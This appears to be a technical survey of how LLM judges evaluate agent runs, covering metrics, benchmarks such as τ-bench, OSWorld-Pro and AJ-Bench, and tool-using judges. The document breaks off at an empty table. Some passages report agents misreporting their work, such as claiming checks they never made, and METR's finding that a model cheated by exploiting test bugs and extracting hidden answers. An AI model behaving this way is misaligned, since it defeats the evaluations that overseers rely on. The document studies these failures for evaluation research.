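# Single-turn and multi-turn LLM evaluators of agent behaviour

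## What the evaluators judge and how their accuracy is measured

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a browser, a shell or a database. One attempt at one task is a run. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, actions and tool outputs. Trajectories get long. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accumulated 750,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over a single question about Formula 1 results. Few teams can pay people to read that much, so they use another language model, called the judge. The judge applies written criteria, called a rubric, and returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score or a preference between two runs. A judge may work alone or with tools, other judges or a simulated customer. The evaluator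 is the whole system that produces the verdict.

A customer might, for example, ask an airline's customer-service agent to move her booking from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent looks up the reservation, calls the tool that changes bookings, and tells her that it has checked the fare rules and that she now flies on Thursday. This doesn't yet establish whether the run went well. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses nearly the same example to distinguish the transcript, where the agent may say a flight is booked, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

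Evaluators judge three properties of such a run. Task completion is whether the world ended in the requested state, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. For this customer, that means one booking, on Thursday, in her name, and no seat still booked for Tuesday.

An agent's account is faithful if it is true to the agent's evidence and its actual reasons. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) breaks the evidence part into checks that a judge can apply one at a time. Under "data faithfulness", every price, date or confirmation number in the agent's messages must appear in what the tools had already returned. Under "execution consistency", every action the agent claims must match an action in the record. The booking agent said it had checked the fare rules. If it never opened them, it fails this check, even if it moved the seat correctly. Reasons are harder to judge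 because the log doesn't directly record why the agent acted. If the agent refuses a change and cites the fare class, the fare class should be what actually led it to refuse.

Safety is whether the agent did harm or exceeded its permission. For example, it may have changed a booking whose fare didn't allow changes, or charged a card without asking. Benchmarks usually measure safety as compliance with a written policy. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* describes a metric called Completion under Policy, which credits a finished task only if the agent broke no rule on the way. Compliance is narrower than avoiding harm, since a policy covers only the harms its writers thought of.

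### Why a programmed check of the final state is not enough

A short program could determine whether the booking task was completed, without any judge. The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. One language model plays the customer, the agent has tools and a policy document, and at the end a script compares the database with a goal state that people wrote beforehand. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

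It also lets a good deal through. Cao and colleagues kept τ-bench's own definition of success and added a gate: a run counts only if it also passes six yes-or-no checks, four of them on policy and truthfulness and two on whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. On the retail tasks GPT-5 fell from a success rate of 0.79 to 0.58, Kimi-K2-Thinking from 0.61 to 0.27 and Mistral-Large-3 from 0.68 to 0.16, so that Kimi and Mistral swapped places. Depending on the agent and the domain, 27% to 78% of the official successes hid at least one violation. GPT-5 did the judging, which invites suspicion, as it was also one of the agents. But when the authors read all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks themselves, they confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them for each agent. (Reading only the flagged runs could not turn up violations that the judge had missed.)

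Some hidden violations are minor. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, broke at least one procedural rule. But the most common violation in the Claude runs, accounting for 449 of 723 recorded instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind.

When the right response to a customer is a refusal, the goal state is an unchanged database, so the check also passes an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

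Some runs are also graded as failures when they should pass, because people write the goal states and sometimes make mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. The faults were goal states that contradicted the policy, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and errors in the database or the grading. With those tasks removed, the average rate at which 13 agents passed a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate under 2% on the faulty tasks. Such a low rate is consistent with tasks that no agent could pass, but it also reflects the fact that the search for faults started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy and came up with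 a better solution for the user than the one the benchmark expected.

A pass-or-fail check also gives the same score to every failure it correctly identifies. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of the code.

More capable agents make these problems worse because they find more ways to satisfy a check without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one task the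 model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon varies by a factor of more than twenty depending on how the cheating runs are scored. It is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if they count as failures, which is METR's usual practice, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they are discarded, and beyond 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

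The programmed check can still be more accurate than a judge at deciding whether the agent handled the task correctly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared both with human labels on 120 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, weighted to represent a full set of 2,160. The check matched the humans in 81.8% of runs, while the judge matched them in only 58.4%. The judge was a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, so a stronger one may well do better. The check is hard to use in a deployed service because, as Im points out, there is no goal state to compare with. Nobody has written down in advance what the database should look like after a particular customer's call.

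### Single-turn and multi-turn evaluators

"Multi-turn" can describe either the run being evaluated or the evaluator. Anthropic's guide calls an evaluation multi-turn when the agent under test takes many steps or converses with a user, which is true of nearly every evaluation of an agent. The word can also describe an evaluator that takes several steps before its verdict, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. From here on, "multi-turn" has only this second meaning. A judge that reads a 200-message transcript and answers in one model call is therefore single-turn, while a judge that reads one sentence, looks up a booking and then answers is multi-turn.

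You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the distinction formally. The judge with a fixed record is a single function:

```
ŷ = J(x, C)
```

Here *x* is what is being judged, such as the trajectory of the booking run; *C* is the context that comes with it, such as the rubric, a reference answer or some example verdicts; *J* is the judge; and *ŷ* is its verdict. The judge's only evidence is *x*, *C* and what the model learned in training. This is often enough, but You et al. describe two ways in which it may not be. The record can omit the state of the world, for example when the booking tool returned "OK" but no one logged the database row. The verdict can also depend on an outside fact that neither the record nor the judge's training supplies, such as whether the fare rule the agent quoted is still in force.

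The other definition is a loop:

```
a_t ~ π(· | s_t)
o_t = Ω(a_t)
s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)
ŷ = g(s_T)
```

The state *s* begins as the trajectory and any initial context. At each step *t*, a policy *π* picks an action *a* based on the current state, *Ω* returns an observation *o*, and *u* updates the state with both. After the final step *T*, the function *g* turns the state into a verdict. In the booking example, the first action might be a query for the customer's reservation. If the row still shows Tuesday, the judge can stop and return a failure on task completion. If it shows Thursday, the next action might be to check whether the fare rules allowed the change.

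The policy can also be a fixed list of checks, provided that at least one of them gathers evidence, tests a specific point or reconsiders a judgement in the light of another check, and that the results are used in the verdict. Repeating a single-turn evaluation does not qualify. For example, if five judges score the same transcript separately and then vote, the vote only combines five single-turn verdicts.

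Multi-turn evaluators come in three kinds. A tool-using judge gathers evidence such as files, database rows, web pages or test results before it decides. The literature often calls this Agent-as-a-Judge, though You et al. also use that name for evaluators that deliberate. A deliberating evaluator has several judges read and answer one another in a debate, whereas a jury only counts their separate votes. An interactive evaluator converses with the agent under test, either as a simulated user or as an auditor probing for bad behaviour. The trajectory does not yet exist when an interactive evaluation starts, and the evaluator's messages help shape it before the evaluator judges it.

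More steps do not guarantee better verdicts, and the gains that You et al. tabulate are uneven. Any such comparison needs a measure of verdict quality.

### Measuring a judge against human labels

Researchers usually have people label a set of runs, then check how closely the evaluator agrees with their labels. Suppose the airline collects 100 booking runs, of which 20 truly succeeded. The evaluator calls 24 of the runs successes and is right about 16 of those.

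| | True success | True failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge: failure | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the successes reported by the judge that are real, 16 out of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the real successes that the judge found, 16 out of 20, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and is low if either one is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels, (16 + 72) out of 100, or 0.88.

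Precision and recall problems affect different users of the judge. An airline that trusts this judge will believe that eight customers have the right booking when they do not, which is a precision problem. A team that uses the judge to select good runs for training will lose four of its twenty good runs, which is a recall problem and probably a less serious one.

The 88% is only eight points better than a judge would score by answering "failure" every time, because 80% of the runs failed. If the agent had succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, that judge would score 95%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises this objection to accuracy for safety evaluations in particular, where one class is often rare.

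Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

The observed agreement *p_o* is 0.88. The chance agreement *p_e* is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 24 successes and 76 failures at random. It would then agree with the labels on a success in 0.24 × 0.20 of the runs and on a failure in 0.76 × 0.80 of them, for a total of 0.656. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. The judge that always answers "failure" has a kappa of zero.

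*Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends a chance-corrected figure such as kappa as the main measure for any judge. Its example is MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers with three possible labels, where raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The advice is sound, but the paper's explanation for the gap does not quite fit these figures. It puts chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.70 or more. A kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement between 0.6 and 0.7.

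*Balanced Accuracy* points out that kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each class is. The judge above, which finds 80% of the successes and wrongly passes 10% of the failures, has a kappa of 0.70 on an agent that succeeds in half its runs, but 0.39 on an agent that succeeds in one run in twenty. Precision drops too, which matters most when the judge is looking for a rare harm. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the shares of successes and failures that the judge labels correctly. It is 0.85 for this judge whatever the agent's success rate, and 0.50 for a judge that always gives the same answer.

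Consistency is easier to measure than any of these because it needs no human labels, but it is a poor substitute because a judge with a steady bias will also be consistent. Im's judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the 2,160 runs but agreed with the programmed check on only 56.2%. Compared with the human labels on task correctness, it wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%.

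The human labels need checking as well. Im had two annotators separately label each run for task correctness, for compliance with the airline's or shop's policy, and for whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on task correctness in 84.2% of cases, a kappa of 0.69. On policy compliance they agreed so poorly at first that they met to settle the criteria and labelled everything again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both annotators now called most runs compliant and would often have agreed by chance. They then resolved their remaining disagreements. A rule that calls every run compliant matched the final labels in an estimated 68.8% of runs, and none of the four evaluators Im tested did better. The evaluators' errors may explain part of this result, but a low score is hard to interpret when two people with the same policy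 document cannot agree on what violates it.

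## Single-turn judges that read a finished run

Single-turn judging began with short texts. In 2023, the MT-Bench paper had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with human votes. G-Eval, from the same year, had GPT-4 write evaluation steps for a criterion such as coherence and then follow them to score a text. A single call can also judge an agent's run, but the run is far longer than a chatbot answer, so the designer has to choose which parts the judge reads.

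### One call, step by step

At each step, an agent working in a web browser leaves a screenshot, the action it took, the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, links and fields on the page. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compares three ways of condensing this material for a judge. In Agent Eval Refine, the judge reads all the actions and reasoning but only the final page, either as a screenshot or as a caption that another model writes. In NNetNav, another model describes what changed from each page to the next, and the judge reads a summary of those changes. The paper's own "simplified judge" reads the user's goal, the page address, action and reasoning at each step, and the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. The extra models in the first two designs only prepare the record, and a single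 call still produces the verdict.

The rubric goes into the same call. The simplified judge has a general rubric for any web task, which covers whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, how efficiently it worked, and whether it got stuck in loops. Other rubrics are specific to the task. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a phone agent might receive the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". There are separate criteria for whether a reservation exists and whether its restaurant, time and number of people are correct. The judge marks each one as pass or fail from the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. It also reads a profile of the user, because the screen would not show which restaurant is the usual one.

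These are pointwise judges, which score one run on its own. A pairwise judge reads two runs of the same task and picks the better one. This helps a team choose between two versions of an agent, but it doesn't show whether either version did the task. A pairwise judge that guesses will be right half the time. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, make a correct guess less likely by planting a single flaw in one of two conversations about a reference document. The judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and which of seven types the flaw is. With five turns per conversation, a random answer has a 1 in 70 chance of being right. The weaker of the 21 judges they tested tended to assign flaws to one particular type, which a test of the preference alone would not have revealed. The conversations involve no tools, so the ranking of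 the judges may not hold for agent runs, but the same scoring could be applied to pairs of them.

Finally, a program has to turn the judge's text into a label. The simplified judge writes its reasoning and then puts each answer between tags that the program searches for. NNetNav asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as a success. This cut-off is part of the evaluator, since moving it to 5 could lower every agent's success rate even if the judge wrote exactly the same text.

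### Web-agent judges against expert labels

To find out how often such verdicts are right, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, forum posts and office software. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled every run for success, side effects and repetition. A second annotator labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, and agreed with the first annotator's success label in 89.3% of cases.

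The 12 judges tested combined the three designs with different models and forms of input. The most precise judge had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. A team that trained an agent on those passed runs would treat many failures as successes.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o, final accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
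| Agent Eval Refine, GPT-4o, final screenshot | 67.6 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Simplified judge, Llama 3.3, final accessibility tree | 67.7 | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3, summary of changes | 52.5 | 82.4 | 64.1 |
| The benchmarks' own programmed checks | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 |

Simpler inputs did at least as well as elaborate ones. The clearest comparison is between the two judges that use Llama 3.3. The one without NNetNav's summaries had 15 points higher precision, but the two also differ in their rubrics and in the 1-to-5 rating, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. The gain in precision over Agent Eval Refine was only about two points. A simplified judge based on GPT-4o mini reached a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both. The authors conclude that the extra information distracts the judge, but the differences are small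 and come from one small model, so they show only that more input doesn't necessarily help.

Without the screenshot or the tree, the same judge still had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%, so it must have based most of its verdicts on the agent's actions and written reasoning. This is a weakness because a judge that reads an agent's account of its own work can accept that account even when the rest of the record contradicts it.

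No judge was best on all five benchmarks, and precision varied widely between benchmarks. The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree had 94.6% precision on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but 63.0% on its harder successor, WorkArena++. Some of that drop occurred because successes were rarer. The experts counted 50% to 69% of each agent's WorkArena runs as successes, but only 9% to 18% of its WorkArena++ runs. Recall, which does not depend on how common successes are, also fell, from 94.6% to 55.8%, so the longer tasks were also harder to judge.

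The programmed checks made the opposite error, missing 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails because the check accepts only the park's name. The database comparison in τ-bench often passes bad runs, but checks that match text or web addresses tend to reject good ones. These wrong rejections also cast doubt on an earlier result, in which the best judge from the Agent Eval Refine project reached 80.6% accuracy on WebArena. That test used WebArena's own checks as the reference, so the judge lost points whenever it correctly passed a run that the checks had wrongly failed.

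Errors of this kind can change which agent appears better. On WebArena, the experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's at 33.3%. The programmed checks reversed the order, with 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen, and so did the GPT-4o judge, with 50.0% and 52.6%. Over all the benchmarks, the judge ranked the four agents as the experts did, but it overstated Qwen's success rate by 9.4 points and Llama's by only 0.5. This variation matters when comparing agents because a constant overestimate would leave the differences between them unchanged.

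Of the other two labels, repetition was much easier to identify than side effects. The best judge, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified repetition with an F1 of 88.4%. GPT-4o found 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but only about one in thirteen of the runs it flagged actually had them. Claude raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the real cases. No judge had a precision above 14.1% for side effects, so a person would still need to check the flagged runs.

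In some of the wrong passes, the agent had not carried out a detail of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another task, the agent had the requested driving time on its screen but reported the task as infeasible instead of answering. The judge described the screen correctly but still passed the run.

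### From one call per step to one call per run

The judges in that test used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may exceed 70% precision. Later judges also read far more of the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts every screenshot of a run into one call and asks for a verdict on every step.

The agents operate a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The benchmark has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For example, a task might have four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. For each step of each run, people labelled which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible in this environment, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. A click on the "New Slide" button is aimed at the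 subgoal of adding a slide, and completes it if the slide appears. People produced 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours of work.

These labels are also reliable. A reviewer labelled each task without seeing the annotator's answers, and agreement between the two (kappa) was at least 0.847 on all four labels.

The first of three main judge designs used one call per step and subgoal. In each call, the judge saw a single step and answered yes or no to whether it was aimed at the given subgoal. If the answer was yes, the judge assessed feasibility, progress and completion in further calls. An average run has 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so the first question alone takes about 500 calls. These calls can run in parallel, but none of them takes into account the fixed order of the subgoals. If an agent is typing into a slide, for example, the right answer may depend on whether it has just created that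 slide or is already working on the next subgoal.

The next design cut the number of calls to roughly one per step and added a memory. Each call listed the subgoals that the judge had assigned to earlier steps, so it had to wait for the call before it. The prompt allowed only subgoals that overlapped with or directly followed the previous one. This design is already multi-turn, although it gathers no evidence from outside the record.

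Wang et al. then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls, and that they could supply all of it at once. Their final design sends every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in one request, along with the list of subgoals and the rule about their order. The judge returns a structured list with the four labels for each step. This removed the large number of calls and the waiting. We don't know whether it also made the verdicts more accurate, because the appendix describing the three designs gives no accuracy for the first two.

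The metric for the final design is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". A judge can't score well on it by always giving the more common answer. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with the human reviewers.

| Label for each step | Human reviewers | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step was aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 |
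| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step made progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge comes close to the humans on completion, although the scoring somewhat overstates its performance. Each label counts only on steps where the previous label was right, so the 94.3 excludes every step on which the judge had already misjudged progress. A fairer measure is the share of subgoals whose final status, completed or not, was judged correctly over the whole run. The judge got 94.1% of these right and the reviewers 95.6%, so it is still close to the humans.

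The judge does worst on feasibility, where it mostly errs by missing infeasible steps. The annotators marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at something infeasible, and the judge marked 5.1%. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning switched off, the same model marked 9.7% of steps as infeasible and scored 67.5 on feasibility, although it scored only 67.8 on completion. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option can look missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a code edit can add both a feature and a bug.

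Those ambiguities can't be the whole explanation, since the human reviewers faced them too and scored 91.6 and 94.1. Another likely cause is that the judge's published prompt leaves out the annotators' written rules. For example, the annotators were told that checking finished work usually does not count as progress, and that creating a substitute for a missing file does not make the original subgoal feasible. The prompt only requests a yes or no on feasibility and progress. Adding the rules would be an easy experiment.

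The benchmark's headline score is the share of tasks in which an agent completed every feasible subgoal. Human annotators determined which subgoals were feasible, and the judge labels which were completed, the label it assigns best. The paper's analysis of which kinds of action fail, such as clicks or drags, deserves more caution because it relies on the judge's weaker progress labels.

### Where reading the record fails

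If the record omits a decisive fact, a better model can only make a better guess. In the web-agent study, the annotators could open the websites when the screenshots were not enough, but the judges could not. Similarly, if the agent never opened the submenu, a judge cannot tell from the record whether the option was there. Judges that inspect the environment can sometimes find the missing fact.

Run length also limits these judges, because the whole run has to fit in one call. The whole-run requests in OSWorld-Pro contained up to hundreds of screenshots and came to around 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the context window, which is the most text and images a model can take in one call. OSWorld-Pro therefore has no judge from another developer for comparison.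 When a run doesn't fit, the designer has to leave parts out or summarise them, and may lose the part that decides the verdict.

A judge may also favour runs from its own model family. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own runs along with those of other agents, and the authors take some reassurance from its ranking itself below four other models. This is weak evidence, because a judge could add several points to its own score and still come fifth. Only human labels on the same agents' runs would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its score.

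Pairwise judges may also prefer whichever run comes first, or the longer one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measures both biases without human labels. It damages a copy of a good answer, for example by cutting sentences or changing numbers, and asks the judge which version is better. The undamaged answer should always win. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. To test for length bias, some damaged copies repeat sentences so that they are longer than the original.

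The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 100 pairs of answers in each of four languages, and it saw each pair in both orders. In English it picked the better answer 81.5% of the time, and it was right seven percentage points more often when the better answer came first. Its two verdicts agreed on only 63% of the pairs. If it declared no ties, these figures imply that it chose whichever answer came first in 22 pairs and whichever came second in 15. These opposite errors mostly cancel in the average, so a small average bias can hide many verdicts that depend on the order.

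On the same assumption, all 63 of the consistent English verdicts were correct, and the Hindi figures imply the same for 67 pairs. Running both orders and discarding the disagreements would have removed every error in those two languages, but left about a third of the pairs without a verdict. It would have worked less well in Swahili, where the judge was consistent on 48% of the pairs and wrong on about one in six of those. The padded copies fooled the judge 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. These figures are rough because there were only ten original answers per language, and a stronger judge may do much better.

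Small errors in tool calls may be harder still for a judge to catch. If the airline's agent passes the wrong date to the booking tool, the run may differ from a good one by only a few characters, and the agent's messages to the customer may still be polite and clear. KC warns that a judge that is reliable on text may prefer the smoother of two runs even when its tool-call arguments are wrong. The framework includes tests for this, which corrupt an argument, swap one tool for another or insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist. However, the published measurements cover only text answers, so the warning is plausible but untested for tool calls. Even so, the judge's input should include the full arguments of each call and the list of available tools, since without the list the judge has little basis for recognising an invented tool.

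### Grading notes for each task

Many of these failures happen because a general rubric leaves the judge to work out what the task required. Grading notes are short statements, written in advance for one task, of what a good run must contain. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, give "Agent should enable Wifi" as an example. Their notes cover tool calls, their order, and the important things the agent must tell the user. For the cereal task, a note that the agent should place the order would have pointed the judge to the step the agent left out.

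The judge reads the run once for each note and answers whether the run satisfies it. The score is the share of notes satisfied:

```
progress = (1/n) × Σ_j J(g_j, τ)
```

Here *g_j* is one of the *n* notes, *τ* is the trajectory, and *J* is 1 if the judge decides that the run satisfies the note and 0 otherwise. A run that satisfies three notes out of five scores 0.6. The authors repeat each call several times and take the majority answer, which is still single-turn judging.

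Splitting the verdict up this way makes it easier to find what went wrong. Chong and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-4o mini attempt one airline task 20 times. Half of the runs scored 0.6 and another 35% scored 0.4. The judge gave the same answers every time it reread these runs, and they traced the problem to a note saying the agent should cancel a particular reservation. The judge's answers changed noticeably on rereading for only two of the 20 runs. Those two are the obvious ones for a person to check first, although the consistent verdicts could still be wrong.

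Judging each criterion separately also reveals failures that a visible success can hide. In the phone benchmark, Claude Opus 5 satisfied 91.6% of the criteria about carrying out an action, such as making a reservation. But it satisfied all the criteria, including those about the right restaurant, time and party size, in only 47.7% of tasks. A judge that checked only whether the agent had made a reservation would have missed most of that gap.

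The notes' effect on accuracy is less clear. Chong and colleagues find that their framework sometimes ranks agents differently than the original benchmarks do. On the airline tasks, for instance, Mistral Nemo overtakes GPT-4o mini when the simulated customer is an expert. But the framework changes the simulated customer and the performance measures as well as the grading, so the new ranking can't be attributed to the notes.

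Notes can also be wrong. The paper's notes were converted from the reference answers of existing benchmarks, so any errors in those answers carry over. The judge can't check a note such as "the booking is now on Thursday" unless the run shows the state of the database.

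## Judges that use tools to check a run

A judge that can query the database can easily check a note such as "the booking is now on Thursday". Other tasks may require the judge to load web pages, run code or click through an application.

### The checking loop

Suppose the airline's agent calls the tool that changes bookings, receives "OK" and tells the customer that she now flies on Thursday. The "OK" meant only that the system had accepted the request. The change then failed, so the database still has her on Tuesday's flight. A single-turn judge will probably pass the run, because the transcript shows a correct call, a success message and a clear reply.

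A tool-using judge first needs the environment as the agent left it. The evaluator can save a copy of the database when the run ends, or it can start from the original database and repeat the agent's actions in order. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the second method in *AJ-Bench*, replaying each recorded action and then giving the judge access to the resulting files, database or desktop.

The judge then chooses what to check. You and colleagues describe several ways of making this choice. Some judges follow fixed rules that match each type of case to a tool. Others call a tool only when the evidence they already have is weak, or let each result determine the next check. For the booking, a short series of checks might look like this:

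| Check | Result | Finding added to the judge's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings in the customer's name | One row, for Tuesday | The change did not take effect |
| Status of the change request | "Failed" | The "OK" in the record was not a confirmation |
| Charges to her card | None | She did not pay for the failed change |

After each finding, the judge decides whether to stop. Here the first row is enough to decide task completion, but the judge would need the third check if the rubric also covered unauthorised charges. Passing a run usually takes more work than failing it, because the judge needs evidence for every requirement to pass a run but can fail it on one contradicting row.

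A log published with AJ-Bench shows the loop on a task where the agent had to move an image to the right side of slide 2. The judge opened the last recorded step, found the image's position in the accessibility tree, and clicked on the image in the live presentation. It then looked up the image's original position, confirmed from the status bar that this was slide 2, and compared the new position with the middle of the slide. It passed the run after six actions.

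### The original Agent-as-a-Judge study

The name "Agent-as-a-Judge" comes from the title of a 2024 paper by Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, who built a judge for agents that write software. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to build a system that recognises emotions in speech. Its requirements include loading a particular dataset in one file, implementing the model in another, and saving the accuracy in a third. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent can't report a model's accuracy before building the model.

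The agents MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands attempted every task, all using GPT-4o. Three of the authors then rated each requirement as met or unmet. Pairs of raters disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so the three discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. Each judge's score is the percentage of requirements on which it matches that consensus.

The judge's design has eight modules. One maps the project's files and their dependencies, one locates the files that a requirement mentions, and one reads them. Others search the code for relevant passages, retrieve relevant parts of the agent's trajectory, plan the next check and store earlier verdicts. The last module, "ask", gives the collected evidence and the requirement to a language model, which labels the requirement "satisfied" or "unsatisfied".

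| Agreement with the human consensus (%) | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn judge, no trajectory | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Tool-using judge, no trajectory | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Single-turn judge, with trajectory | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Tool-using judge, with trajectory | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| One human rater, on average | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Answering "unmet" every time | 77.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |

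The single-turn judge looks weaker than its raw agreement suggests when compared with the last row, which is calculated from the share of requirements that the humans considered met. On OpenHands without the trajectory, it did only three points better than a judge that always answers "unmet". Kappa, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.11 for the single-turn judge and 0.80 for the tool-using one.

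The tool-using judge also matched the consensus more often than the average rater did in four of the six comparisons. But the majority vote of the three raters matched it more often than the judge did, at 94% to 95%. The raters had an advantage because their ratings had shaped the consensus.

Zhuge and colleagues added the modules one at a time to find out which mattered, measuring agreement on the OpenHands runs. With "ask" alone, agreement was 65.0%. It rose to 76.0% with the map of the project, 82.2% with file reading and 90.4% with the module that locates files. Adding code search lowered it to 86.1%, so they removed that module. Retrieval from the trajectory left agreement almost unchanged on these runs, at 90.2%, but raised it from 83.9% to 86.6% on GPT-Pilot's runs. Planning then lowered the OpenHands figure to 88.5%, and memory to 88.0%.

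The final version left out search, planning and memory. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that plans were unstable and that one mistaken verdict in memory could affect later ones. The last two drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the study offers no evidence that planning its own checks helped the judge. A fixed procedure for finding and reading the right files did help.

These projects were also small enough that all the code usually fitted into one call, so much of the gain may have come from selecting evidence rather than obtaining new evidence. The single-turn judge cost nearly as much because nothing narrowed down what it read.

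The agreement figures may be somewhat high, since the modules were chosen using runs that also appear in the results. The figures also measure agreement about what the files contain more than about whether the software works. None of the eight modules ran the code, one rater reported executing nothing, and another saw no need to. A script that looked right but crashed could therefore have satisfied both the judge and some of the raters.

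### The same models with and without tools

AJ-Bench covers a wider range of work, with 155 tasks and 516 runs in three domains. In the search domain, agents answer questions such as which films opened on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge can open web pages to check each answer. In the data domain, agents reorganise files or change records in a Postgres database. In the graphical domain, they edit slides, text documents and spreadsheets.

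The labels for the data and graphical runs come from programmed checks that people reviewed and corrected. People also labelled the deep-search answers, which each take several steps of research. The labels for the 27 wide-search runs, which require many facts at once, are the majority vote of six language models, so scores on those runs measure agreement with other models.

Shi and colleagues tested 13 models as single-turn judges. To save money, they ran only two of these, GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools on the whole benchmark. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for those two and for Gemini 3 Pro, the best single-turn judge. The final column gives the score a judge would get by passing every run, calculated from the published error rates.

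| Subset (number of runs) | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek, no tools | DeepSeek, tools | Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
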